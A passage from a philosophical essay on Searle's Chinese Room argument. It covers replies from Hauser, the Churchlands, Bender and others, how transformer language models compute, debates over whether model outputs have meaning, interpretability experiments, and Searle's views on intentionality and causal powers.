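Most critics accept the man's word that he understands no Chinese, but the philosopher Larry Hauser did not. According to the encyclopedia, Hauser thought Searle had no right to infer that he didn't understand Chinese just because this seemed "quite obvious" to him. Descartes had made a similar mistake when he inferred that he could exist without his body because he could clearly imagine doing so. People who understand a language normally know that they do, but Hauser thought there could be exceptions, and the man in the room might be one.

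Such exceptions do seem to occur with other abilities. Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain say they can't see a light, yet can point to it when asked to guess. But we can look at what the man does as well as what he says about himself. Suppose someone passes in a slip saying in Chinese that the building is on fire. If he understood it, even unconsciously, we might expect him to get up. Instead, he will look up the shapes in the rule book, hand out an answer, which might well be a desperate request to open the door, and wait calmly for the next slip.

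So there is good behavioural evidence for Searle's claim that the man doesn't understand Chinese. But that evidence doesn't show that nobody wrote the request, since a virtual mind might have.

### Asking for a definition

Pinker thought that Searle was only exploring facts about the English word "understand", which people are reluctant to use unless certain typical conditions hold, and that nothing of scientific importance depends on those facts. Schank had given the word a technical meaning in 1978. When he said that SAM understood a story, he meant that it could build a linked chain of causes representing what had happened. A program can certainly do that, and Searle didn't deny it. He was using the word in its ordinary sense, and said that he needed only clear cases, such as his car, which understands nothing.

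Searle had cited Herbert Simon's early claims for AI. In *A Chinese Room that Understands* (2002), which the encyclopedia summarizes, Simon and Eisenstadt argued that nobody could settle the dispute without a definition of "understand" that provides a test. They distinguished two versions of strong AI. They accepted that Searle had refuted logical strong AI, the claim that any program that passes the Turing test *must* understand. But they thought his argument did not affect empirical strong AI, the claim that it is *possible* to program a computer to convincingly meet the ordinary criteria for understanding. They considered the evidence for this second claim overwhelming.

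Simon and Eisenstadt compared the room to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to unconscious cues from its trainer. Careful observation exposed Hans, and they thought it would expose the man in the room too. They didn't explain how, but the slip about the fire would be one way.

Simon and Eisenstadt's test for understanding used the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's idea of an intension, which is roughly a criterion for deciding what a word applies to. Someone who has the intension of "hamburger" can pick out hamburgers and reject cheese sandwiches. They examined three actual programs and concluded that computers can acquire intensions by associating words with things they detect through sensors. They thought it easier to establish that a machine understands than that a person does, because we can inspect how the machine works.

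This definition can be tested, but Searle would not accept it, for the same reason he rejected the robot reply. A test can show that a machine meets a definition, but not that the definition captures what people mean by understanding. Searle offered no test of his own. That is not a decisive objection, since people could recognize clear cases of gold long before chemists could define it, but it leaves him with little to say about unclear cases.

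### What philosophers think

In a 1995 letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett wrote that the Chinese Room was popular with non-experts, but that "just about everyone who knows anything about the field dismissed it long ago". Twenty-five years later, Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, although not everyone answered every question. One question was whether the Chinese Room understands. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the answers of 1,031 respondents:

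| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Accept or lean towards "doesn't understand" | 67.12% |
| Accept or lean towards "understands" | 17.85% |
| Other | 15.13% |

A further 122 skipped the question or were not familiar enough with it to answer.

By this count, philosophers who think the room doesn't understand outnumber those who think it does by nearly four to one. That doesn't quite prove Dennett wrong, because he was talking about Searle's argument, and the survey asked only about the room. The Churchlands, for example, rejected the argument but would still have answered "doesn't understand". The wording also doesn't distinguish between the man, the whole system and a virtual mind, so two philosophers who gave the same answer may have been judging different things.

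Most respondents did not rule out machine minds either. When PhilPapers asked which groups have some conscious members, only 3 per cent accepted or leaned towards including the AI systems of 2020. For future AI systems, 39 per cent did so and 27 per cent rejected or leaned against including them. The 39 per cent and the 67 per cent who denied that the room understands add up to more than 100, so some philosophers probably hold both views. Searle could have agreed with them, as long as they didn't think the program alone would make the machine conscious.

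## Whether the argument applies to neural networks and language models

Schank's group wrote SAM's restaurant script by hand, and whoever wrote the four-rule book about burnt hamburgers had to know Chinese. Nobody writes the rules of a large language model, which is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Its developers choose a general design, and training sets the billions of numbers that determine what the model does. Searle aimed his argument at hand-written rules, which raises the question of whether it also covers large language models.

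### The Churchlands on networks

In their 1990 *Scientific American* article, which included the luminous room, Churchland and Churchland also argued that AI based on hand-written rules had poor prospects, though not for Searle's reasons. Signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain, yet such programs took far longer than an animal to recognise an object. The more knowledge programmers gave them, the longer they took to find the relevant piece. The Churchlands concluded that the programs' design was wrong and that engineers should study the brain's.

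They described a simple network with three layers of units, loosely modelled on neurons. An input gives each unit in the first layer a level of activity, and together these levels form a vector. Each unit passes its level to every unit in the next layer through a connection whose strength is called a weight. If two units have levels of 0.5 and 1, and their connections to a third have weights of 0.4 and −0.1, the third unit receives 0.5 × 0.4 + 1 × (−0.1) = 0.1. Each layer turns one vector into another until the last layer gives the answer. To train the network, people supply examples of inputs with the right outputs, and a procedure adjusts the weights until the network produces those outputs, so nobody needs to know a rule that connects the two.

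According to the Churchlands, a neural network transforms vectors rather than following rules for manipulating symbols, although it may learn to manipulate symbols as one of its skills. They held that Searle's argument was directed only at symbol manipulators, so it would not apply to neural networks even if it were sound. They thought the brain was a computer of the same kind as these networks.

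Searle objected to programs because they are formal, and the multiplication of numbers in a neural network is as formal as matching shapes. This is true even though a trained network stores what it has learned differently from the four-rule book. In the book, everything about burning is in the rule that mentions 焦. What a network has learned about hamburgers is spread over many weights that also help with other subjects, and the network works almost as well if it loses a few of them.

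### The Chinese gym

Searle replied that an ordinary computer can compute anything a network can. The network has many units working at once, while the computer takes the steps one after another. Most networks in 1990 were programs running on ordinary computers. The man in the room could therefore carry out a network's computation by himself, and he still wouldn't know any Chinese.

Searle also imagined a version in which a gym full of men who speak only English carry out the operations of a neural network's units and connections. With the right adjustments, the gym gives correct answers to Chinese questions. Searle held that the gym as a whole still has no way to learn what any Chinese word means.

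The Churchlands answered that no neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English either. They also pointed out that a gym is much too small to simulate a brain. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 10³ connections each, so a simulation with one person for each neuron and each connection would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than the population of 10,000 Earths. If that many people copied every pathway of a human brain, the Churchlands thought we should presume that this slow and peculiar brain could think, though they admitted there was no guarantee.

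The gym is a weaker thought experiment than the room. As in Block's China, nobody does enough of the work to report on the whole, so the men's ignorance of Chinese is weak evidence about the gym. Searle's point about the single man is harder to answer. A man who works through a network by hand goes through the network's own steps, only one at a time. The Churchlands could still say that two machines may give the same answers in different ways and that the way matters, but here they would have to hold that understanding depends on when the steps happen or on what carries them out. Searle could accept that, since he denied only that the computation is enough for understanding.

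### How a language model produces a word

Current language models are much larger than the Churchlands' network and have a more complicated design, the transformer. They first split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then looks up a vector for each token. Each vector is learned during training and serves as a first estimate of what its token contributes.

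The vectors next pass through a series of layers, many of which use a mechanism called attention to bring in information from the surrounding text. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat", whose vector may at first reflect both animals and sport, but lose the animal part if "baseball" came earlier. In a toy version with two numbers per vector, the first number stands for animals, the second stands for sport, and "bat" starts as (1, 1).

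1. From each token's vector, the model uses learned weights to calculate a query (what the token is looking for), a key (what it has to offer) and a value (what it will pass on).
2. It compares the query of "bat" with each key by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. Say that this gives a score of 1.4 for "baseball" and 0 for "bat" itself.
3. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, using the formula eˢ ÷ (sum of eˢ for all the scores), where s is a token's score. The shares are about 0.8 and 0.2.
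4. It adds the corresponding share of each value to the vector for "bat". If the values are (−1, 1) for "baseball" and (0, 0) for "bat", the new vector is (1, 1) + 0.8 × (−1, 1) = (0.2, 1.8).

The vector now leans heavily towards sport. Real models use vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely stands for one clear concept such as "animals". Other layers, between the attention layers, process each token's vector separately, more like the Churchlands' network. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe these layers as the main place where a model adds learned facts, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco.

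At the end, the model uses the last token's vector to score every token in its vocabulary, and the formula from step 3 turns the scores into probabilities. After "The burger was burnt, so he refused to", the scores might be 3 for "eat", 2 for "pay" and −1 for "sing". If these were the only candidates, their probabilities would be about 72, 27 and 1 per cent. The model picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

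During training, the model predicts the next token of an existing text, and a procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Counting how often each sequence of words occurs would work less well. Schüle (2024) explains in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten words, and that hardly any of them occur in even the largest collection of text. A network can still give sensible probabilities for sequences that were not in its training text.

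### Doing the arithmetic by hand

Every one of these steps is arithmetic, so a person could do it with a pencil. He would need a table of the weights, a short list of instructions and some dice for the random choice. The work would be slow. In a small model with 1.7 billion weights, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. At one operation per second, the man would need

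3.4 × 10⁹ ÷ (3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 106 years

for each token, and the leading models are much larger. But Searle needed only the possibility in principle, and that is as clear for a language model as it was for SAM.

The man with the weights would have even less to go on than Searle, who could at least see Chinese characters. He would see only numbers such as 66291, and couldn't tell whether they stood for Chinese, English, or even text, since the same design can also process images or protein sequences. Having him do the training wouldn't help, because adjusting the weights is also arithmetic. The premise that someone could run any program without coming to understand Chinese therefore applies to language models too, and so does the familiar objection that something other than the man might understand.

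### Bender's thought experiments

The linguist Emily Bender has argued for years that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. Her argument, unlike Searle's, is about what a learner could work out from the evidence it gets. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns and in time learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

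The octopus can handle small talk. When A describes a new coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it, the octopus can get by with general praise. But Bender and Koller thought it would fail when A reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

This has not held up well as a prediction about language models. A current model will give sensible advice about a bear because its training text includes a great deal about bears, sticks and frightened people, whereas the octopus had only the chat of two islanders. But Bender and Koller also claimed that the octopus doesn't know what "bear" refers to even when its replies are good, and better replies don't refute that.

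Bender's later thought experiment allows for the larger supply of text. You are in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time and every Thai book that has no pictures, but nothing in any other language. If you knew no Thai, you might notice which strings are common and which tend to occur together, and eventually write passable Thai sentences. Bender argues that you would still not know what they were about. The library resembles Harnad's Chinese dictionary but contains far more text. Here too, a human reader might use what she already knows to start working out meanings, perhaps from a long list of dates.

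Bender's and Searle's arguments lead to different conclusions about robots. Searle thought a camera would supply only more symbols, whereas Bender's thought experiments depend on what pictures and direct experience would add. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) classes language models among "synthetic media generating machines" that respond with "apparently coherent text". The word "apparently" reflects her earlier claim that readers supply the coherence.

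### Whether an output can mean anything without an intention

The philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue for a conclusion about what a model writes, whatever may be going on inside it:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whatever produces it has the right kinds of intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
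3. Therefore the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

They support the claim about intentions with an example in which a woman called Sita sees something in the window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, so they naturally think she means that. Most people will still judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently.

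The argument then has to extend to words that are not ambiguous. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reason that marks and sounds get their meaning only from conventions. But many conventions are possible, and something has to settle which one a speaker is using. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't require Sita to think about conventions as she talks. It is enough that she has a separate concept for each kind of bat, and that one of these concepts explains why she spoke.

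To support their claim about models, they point out that tokens such as "appiness" are not units of meaning, and that "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. They add that a transformer cannot determine whether its vectors encode language, amino acids or "the brain activity of a fish". If Sita tells someone how to get to New York University by subway, she remembers which train goes there and says so. They argue that the model has no memories of trains, only of which tokens tend to follow which.

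What they say about "bat" is true only of the vector that the model first looks up, which the attention layers then change. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) tested whether these changes matter by activation patching, which means copying internal vectors from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. The study swapped the vectors of ambiguous words between contexts that called for different senses. In GPT-2 Small, for one class of these words, the overlap between sets of predicted tokens was 0.34–0.41 when early layers were swapped, 0.71–0.78 for middle layers, and 0.94–0.97 for late ones. The late figure is unsurprising because little computation remains after those layers. The middle layers are better evidence that the model's vectors carry the sense of a word and that this affects its output.

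This matters because Hattiangadi and Schoubye require little of an intention. In Sita's case, it need only be an internal state that corresponds to one kind of bat and explains what she says. A state that differs with the sense of "bat" and helps to cause the next word partly meets that requirement. They could still reply that the state corresponds to a pattern in how the word "bat" is used, not to bats. But then they need an argument about what internal states represent, and the way a tokeniser splits words doesn't provide one.

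Mandelkern and Linzen, whose view Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss, also oppose the claim about intentions, relying on externalism. Suppose that Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano. But her false statement is still about Peano, because she took the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model likewise takes its words from a community that already uses them with meaning. On this view, the octopus was also hearing words that already had an established use, not just clicks.

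Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor, so taking over a word's reference requires an intention to use it as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that some such intention may be necessary, but think it would be so minimal that there is no clear reason to deny that a model has it. The disagreement seems hard to settle, because a model trained to continue text as people would does conform to their use of "Napoleon", but conforming to a use is not obviously the same as intending to conform to it.

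If the outputs are meaningless, it seems odd that people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with an example adapted from Putnam, in which an ant crawling over sand happens to leave a trail that looks like an English sentence. A passer-by will read it as one, though the ant said nothing. They call this "ersatz" meaning, and hold that users read a model's answers the same way. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a model's answer is not an accident like the ant's trail. If asked whether any mammals can fly, a good model will name bats almost every time because of what people have written about them.

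### Meaning from the relations between words

Linguists have long hypothesized that words which occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Language models use this pattern, since training gives such words similar vectors. This doesn't show that a word's meaning consists entirely of its relations to other words, but conceptual role semantics, which Searle's critics had already used against him, holds something close to that view. In 2022 Piantadosi and Hill applied conceptual role semantics to language models, arguing that a model can recover meanings from the relations among its tokens without separate access to the things the words refer to.

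The view is most plausible for words like "and". According to many of its supporters, to mean *and* by a word is to use it by two rules: from A and B you may infer "A and B", and from "A and B" you may infer either one. The word doesn't name an object, so a model that follows these rules would seem to have everything a speaker needs to mean *and*.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern. An AND-gate's output is on only when both inputs are on, but nobody thinks the circuit is stating a conjunction. The pattern becomes logic only when A and B can be true or false, so "and" can't mean anything in a model's output unless the sentences it joins have meaning.

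This shows that "and" can't be the first word to acquire a meaning. A supporter of conceptual role theory can accept that, since on this theory a whole network of words acquires meaning together. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have another argument that applies to the whole network. Their example is an imaginary language, English\*, which has the same grammar as English but completely different word meanings, and whose speakers produce exactly the same text. A model trained on their text would end up with the same weights, so the weights can't determine which set of meanings is right. It might be hard to find a second interpretation that makes all those sentences sensible things to say. But if there is one, relations between words are not enough, and something outside the model must determine what its text is about.

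### Concepts shared between languages

People used to argue about meaning without any knowledge of what was happening inside the machine. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, can now provide some of that knowledge.

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model stores a separate concept for each language or shares one across several. They studied EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights trained mainly on European languages. In their example, they prompt the model for the French translation of *seelik*, Estonian for "skirt". They also have it translate the word for "mill" from Spanish into English and from Polish into Russian, and average the internal vectors recorded at the word to be translated. They then replace the vectors for *seelik* with this average. If the model now writes *moulin*, French for "mill",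 the vectors must have carried the concept independently of the languages they came from, since neither "mill" translation involved French.

The full experiment used 256 pairs of concepts, many more combinations of languages, and English, Russian and Chinese as output languages. For most language pairs, the model produced the inserted concept at least as accurately as when it translated the word for that concept. Körner and colleagues repeated the test on 26 versions of EuroLLM saved during training and found that the shared concepts appeared early and then became more refined. When native speakers checked the outputs, the wrong answers were more often close to the target, such as "dress" for "skirt", than completely wrong.

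Some of the apparent improvement came from resolving ambiguous words, not from better translation. For example, the French *avocat* can mean either a lawyer or an avocado, but averaging over several languages, few of which share this ambiguity, pushed the model towards "lawyer". The experiment also covered only nouns and single-word translations. Still, it is good evidence that the model does more than match strings in one language with strings in another. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports similar sharing for grammatical concepts.

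Beckmann and Queloz discuss an earlier case in which researchers found a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers held this pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

### A board that the model never saw

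Beckmann and Queloz also describe experiments on Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "E3, D3, C5". It never received the rules or saw a board. In Othello, a player who traps a row of the opponent's discs flips them to his own colour, so one move can change many squares, and a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square. The model still produced legal moves almost every time, even in the quarter of all possible games that the researchers had kept out of its training.

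To find out how, the researchers trained a small program, called a probe, to predict the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The best early probes were wrong in 1.7 per cent of cases. A later team found that a much simpler kind of probe works nearly perfectly if it labels discs "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". A probe might find information that the model doesn't use, so both teams also altered the model's internal record of the board, for instance by changing the colour of one disc. The model then made moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one, so it was evidently using the record to choose its moves.

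Othello has only 64 squares and fixed rules, yet even there the model seemed to rely less on its record of the board towards the end of a game, when simpler shortcuts were enough. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that models combine shallow tricks with mechanisms that deserve comparison with human understanding. In their view, understanding is mainly grasping connections, and a model that uses the same internal state for the bridge however it is described has grasped some of them.

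### Which of Searle's premises the experiments affect

These experiments do not challenge the premise that programs are formal or the premise that human minds have contents. The man with the pencil could carry out the Golden Gate experiment if someone told him to replace certain numbers with larger ones. The model's answers would then keep returning to the Golden Gate Bridge, and he would not notice the change.

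Of Searle's premises, such findings could affect only the one that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, and only when combined with a theory of meaning. If an internal state gets its meaning from its role in a system, the experiments are direct evidence that training can produce states with rich and stable roles. Searle would ask why the record in Othello-GPT is about Othello, since it would fit any other game with the same structure equally well, just as he had asked why the symbols in the room should not be chess moves. An experiment can show that a state tracks the squares and guides the moves, but not that this is enough for the state to be about them.

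Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks that no discovery about a model's inner workings could close this gap. He holds that an utterance has meaning within a practice in which people hold one another to what they say, ask for reasons and withdraw their trust. A model's outputs enter that practice, but only people judge them and answer for them. He treats evidence that models can sometimes report on their own internal states as evidence about causes, which doesn't give a model standing in the practice. The experiments therefore can neither refute nor support his position. He leaves open whether future institutions might give artificial systems that standing.

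Theories that explain meaning by causes and history make it more plausible that a language model's words have meaning, but they don't support strong AI. Suppose a trained model's states are about hamburgers because training selected them for their usefulness in continuing what people wrote about hamburgers. Now suppose someone sets a second model's 1.7 billion weights by rolling dice and happens to get exactly the same numbers. The two models run the same program and give the same answers, but on such a theory only the trained model's word "hamburger" refers to anything, because only that model has the right history. Searle would then be right that the program is not enough for meaning, but it would be wrong to conclude that the trained model's words are meaningless.

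## The mental states that Searle says programs cannot give

Searle would say that the word "hamburger" means nothing to a language model, even if causes and history make the model's word refer to hamburgers. He distinguished the aboutness of minds from two things that people easily mistake for it, and held that a program can supply only those two.

### Three kinds of intentionality

A woman who has walked all day in the sun wants a glass of water. Her desire has intrinsic intentionality, because it is about water without anyone interpreting it. If she writes "I want some water" in her diary, the sentence has derived intentionality, because it is about water only through the way English speakers use those words. If she says that her lawn wants water too, she is describing as-if intentionality. The lawn has no desires, but it behaves a little as if it did, because the grass will wilt if it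 stays dry.

Derived intentionality is real, although it depends on people. A map is about a town, for example, and can show a bridge in the wrong place. As-if intentionality is only a way of talking. Searle thought we talk this way because our tools are extensions of our purposes. We want a door to open when someone comes, so it seems natural to say that the door "knows" when to open.

McCarthy had written that thermostats can have beliefs, and Searle asked his readers to take the idea seriously for one minute. Beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and he could not see how a "hunk of metal" on the wall could have beliefs like these. If it did, minds would be everywhere, and we could never learn from AI research what distinguishes a mind from a liver. He thought that any theory of the mind has to start from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats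 don't, though he admitted that he was asserting this without argument.

A chess program involves two of the three kinds of intentionality. The notation it prints has derived intentionality, because players use it to stand for moves. If a player says the program wants her bishop, she is attributing to it what Searle would call as-if intentionality.

Photographs are harder to classify. Block (1995), in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, notes that we have a lot of freedom with derived content. We could decide that the name "McCarthy" now stands for Minsky. We have much less freedom with a photograph of Turing, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because it is still a photograph of Turing even if a viewer takes it for a picture of someone else. Some of Searle's critics conclude that causal connections can give a physical thing its own intentionality, and that an interpretation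 is only a theory about that intentionality and may be false.

Searle could reasonably answer that a photograph carries traces of light, as mud carries a fox's tracks, and becomes a picture of someone only when people use it as one. But who was in front of the camera doesn't depend on any observer, and his critics hope to explain meaning using facts of this sort.

### Whether any intentionality is intrinsic

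Dennett thought that nothing has intrinsic intentionality, not even a thirsty person. According to the encyclopedia, he regarded attributing beliefs and desires, including to ourselves, as a tool for predicting behaviour. Someone playing against a chess program can't follow its millions of operations, but by assuming that it wants to win, she can predict that it will take an undefended queen. Dennett thought we have the same kind of reason to attribute desires to one another.

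Searle had already objected in 1980 that the difference between minds and other things can't depend only on the observer. If it did, anyone could choose to treat hurricanes as having minds and people as having none. Dennett has a good answer, because an observer can't choose whether a prediction succeeds. A forecaster who bases predictions on a hurricane's supposed desires will do worse than one who measures air pressure.

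A more difficult problem is that a prediction is itself about something. Suppose the chess player's prediction is about the program's next move only because someone else could usefully attribute that prediction to her. That person's attribution is also about something, so it needs a further interpreter, and so on. Dennett has argued elsewhere that our intentionality derives from natural selection, which has no thoughts but shaped our brains to do useful things. This ends the regress only if a history of selection can make a state be about something without an interpreter. If it can, it is not obvious why we should call the resulting intentionality derived.

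The American philosopher Fred Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add, and that people add by using them. But his reason was the externalist view that a state has genuine content only if natural selection or learning produced it in the right way.

The difference between Dretske and Searle is clearest in a case where lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of a living person. The copy's brain has all the causal powers of the original, so Searle should say that it has real thoughts from the first moment. According to the encyclopedia, Dretske's view implies that it has only counterfeit ones. On that view the copy's origin matters, just as a perfect forgery of a banknote is still not money, because it came from the wrong place.

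Block gives a version with only a brain, in which the swamp brain goes through the same process as your brain does when you think that Bernini vandalized the Pantheon. It might feel just the same to the swamp brain, but no information about Bernini has ever reached it, and it has no idea what the Pantheon is. Block finds it hard to accept that it is thinking about either. If he is right, consciousness is not enough to make a thought be about Bernini. Dretske's theory also leaves more room for machine beliefs than his remark about adding machines suggests, since a machine that learned in the right way could have real beliefs.

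### Why Searle tied intentionality to consciousness

In 1980 Searle described intentional states mostly by their content. The belief that it is raining has conditions of satisfaction, because it is true only if it is raining. It also has what he called a direction of fit. If there is no rain, the belief is mistaken and should change, but a farmer's wish for rain is not mistaken if none comes. Searle pointed out that the belief, unlike a symbol in a program, has no particular shape, since people can express it in any number of sentences in different languages.

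He later held that a state with intrinsic intentionality must be at least potentially conscious. It needn't be conscious all the time. A woman who is fast asleep still believes that Paris is in France, and may still want a glass of water. Searle's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An intentional state presents its object under some aspect. Someone who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H₂O, although they are the same stuff.
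2. While she is asleep, there is nothing in her head except neurons and what they are doing, and no description of neurons tells us whether the desire is for water or for H₂O.
3. The desire is for water because that is how it would present itself if it became conscious.
4. So a state that could never become conscious has no aspect, and is not an intentional state.

If this view is right, nothing in a computer has intrinsic intentionality unless the computer could be conscious. The view also helps explain why Searle gave so much weight to what the man in the room could notice.

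The second step is open to doubt. The sleeper's brain connects water with thirst and rivers but not with hydrogen, and a functionalist would say that these connections make the desire a desire for water.

Block questioned the word "potentially" in Searle's claim that mental states must be at least potentially conscious. Searle allowed that a blockage in the brain might keep some people from ever being conscious of a desire for water. He still counted the desire as mental, since the same brain state makes other people aware of wanting water. Block replied that many English speakers pronounce a hard "g" in "finger" but not in "singer", which comes from the verb "sing". If you tell them that "to bling" is to look under tables, they will call a person who does it a "blinger", without the hard "g". They seem to follow a rule, though they can't find it by introspection, and Searle denied that such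 rules are mental. But we can imagine people who have the same brain states as these speakers and are conscious of the rule. By Searle's reasoning, ordinary speakers would then have the rule in their minds too, behind a blockage.

Searle could avoid this by reading "potentially" more strictly, but he might then have to give up the blocked desire for water. The link to consciousness is therefore harder to defend than the claim that thermostats don't believe anything. According to the encyclopedia, without that link someone could hold that a program produces understanding but not consciousness.

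### The argument from causal powers

Searle's positive view was that brains produce minds in the way that other organs produce their effects. In 1980 he combined it with the Chinese Room in an argument with two premises:

1. Certain processes in the brain are enough to produce intentionality.
2. Running a program is never enough by itself to produce intentionality.
3. So the brain doesn't produce intentionality just by running a program.
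4. Anything else that produces intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's.
5. So nobody could create a mind artificially just by writing a program. They would also have to duplicate those causal powers.

The third step follows from the first two. Searle called the fourth a trivial consequence of the first, which is true if "equal" powers are just powers sufficient to produce a mind. The fourth step then means only that whatever produces a mind is able to produce one. On this reading it doesn't rule out any machine, and the case against strong AI depends entirely on the second premise, which rests on the Chinese Room.

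Searle sometimes wrote as if his argument showed more than it does. He called stones, toilet paper and water pipes "the wrong kind of stuff" to have intentionality. He also thought intentionality was as likely to depend on its specific biochemistry as milk production is. These guesses may be sensible, but they don't follow from the argument, which would be just as sound if the right arrangement of pipes had the necessary powers.

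Searle's argument allows for minds other than human ones. His first premise covers animals too, and he thought that an artificial machine could obviously think if it had a nervous system sufficiently like ours, with neurons, axons and dendrites. He reasoned that if you duplicate the causes exactly, you duplicate the effects.

Searle accused his opponents of dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body. He argued that if a mind is a program, indefinitely many things besides the brain could run it, including an immaterial soul. Some functionalists accept that a soul could run it, but it is odd to call them dualists for this reason. People who accept that a clock can be made of brass or quartz don't believe that telling the time is separate from the physical world.

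Searle called his position biological naturalism. In *The Problem of Consciousness*, he wrote that neurobiological processes in the brain cause conscious states, which are "higher level features of the brain". He often compared this with water, whose molecules make it liquid although no single molecule is liquid. He didn't say which properties of neurons cause consciousness. The closest he came in that article was saying that different rates of firing in different arrangements of neurons cause all the variety of conscious life. This is awkward for him, because a simulated brain would copy those rates and arrangements.

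### The charge of favouring one material

Many critics have accused Searle of substance chauvinism, a prejudice in favour of the material we are made of. R. Sharvy called his 1983 reply to Searle "It Ain't the Meat, it's the Motion". J. Maloney defended Searle in a 1987 paper, "The Right Stuff".

According to the encyclopedia, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden argued in 1988 that insofar as we understand the brain at all, we understand it by looking at what its parts do with information. From a psychologist's point of view, she wrote, the brain's biochemistry matters only for the "information-bearing functions" that depend on it. She also thought that intentionality was too poorly understood for an argument to rely on it heavily.

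Searle answered that "information" is ambiguous. When a person reads a story and answers questions, she processes information in a sense that implies understanding, and computers don't do that. Computers do process information in a weaker sense, because they take something in, change it and put something out, but so do stomachs and hurricanes. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, Searle gave the example of seeing a car come towards him. A computer model of vision might print "There is a car coming toward me", whereas his own visual system produces an experience.

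Searle supported this with a famous 1959 study of the frog's eye. He said the study explains the frog's vision by anatomy and physiology, and nobody complains that it leaves out the frog's program. But the passage he quoted describes a nerve fibre that fires when the edge of an object moves into the fibre's field and stops there, whatever the shape of the edge. The passage describes what the fibre responds to and hardly mentions chemistry, so Boden could have used it as an example of an information-bearing function.

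Searle's official position allowed for minds made of silicon or green slime, so it is unfair to call that position chauvinist. The charge is fairer when applied to his confidence that water pipes couldn't understand, since he couldn't say what they lacked.

Some recent writers have tried to fill this gap by appealing to features of living things. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* (2026) describes a renewed debate in which Block, among others, has reconsidered "meat-based" approaches, which hold that consciousness may depend on both the brain's functions and the biological mechanisms that carry them out. The British neuroscientist Anil Seth, who connects consciousness with how living bodies regulate themselves, defends an intermediate view called "substrate flexibility", which allows for consciousness in more than one material.

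Seth's book *Being You* opens with a thought experiment, which Lundh (2026) recounts in a review. A scientist offers to replace your brain with a machine that is its equal in every way, so that nobody could tell the difference from outside. The machine won't decay, and you might live for ever, but the scientist can't guarantee that you will still be conscious. Someone who hesitates shows that the machine's behaviour doesn't settle the question of consciousness for them, not that the machine would lack it.

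Stibel (2026), in *From chemistry to cognition*, makes the more definite proposal that consciousness arises when an organism has to settle conflicts between processes that keep it alive, as when a thirsty animal is in danger at the waterhole. Artificial consciousness would then require a system that maintains itself under real constraints, and greater cognitive sophistication would not be enough. Stibel at least names a causal power that brains have and present computers lack, which would also give a reason for excluding Searle's pipes.

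It is less clear why self-maintenance should have to be biological. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* (2026) grants that a simulated metabolism is physically different from a real one and that the difference may matter to consciousness. But it points out that a physical difference alone does not show that biology is necessary, because the simulated process might perform a similar function. Experiments could help answer the question. The encyclopedia mentions work on anaesthesia which suggests that people lose consciousness when the flow of information between brain regions breaks down. Evidence that consciousness depends on something as abstract as that flow would support functionalism, while evidence that it depends on something inside the neurons would support Searle's view.

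### A wall that runs WordStar

In his 1990 address, Searle also raised a new objection to the idea that the brain is a computer. He had always assumed that computers, at least, really do manipulate symbols, but he now thought this was a mistake he should have seen ten years earlier.

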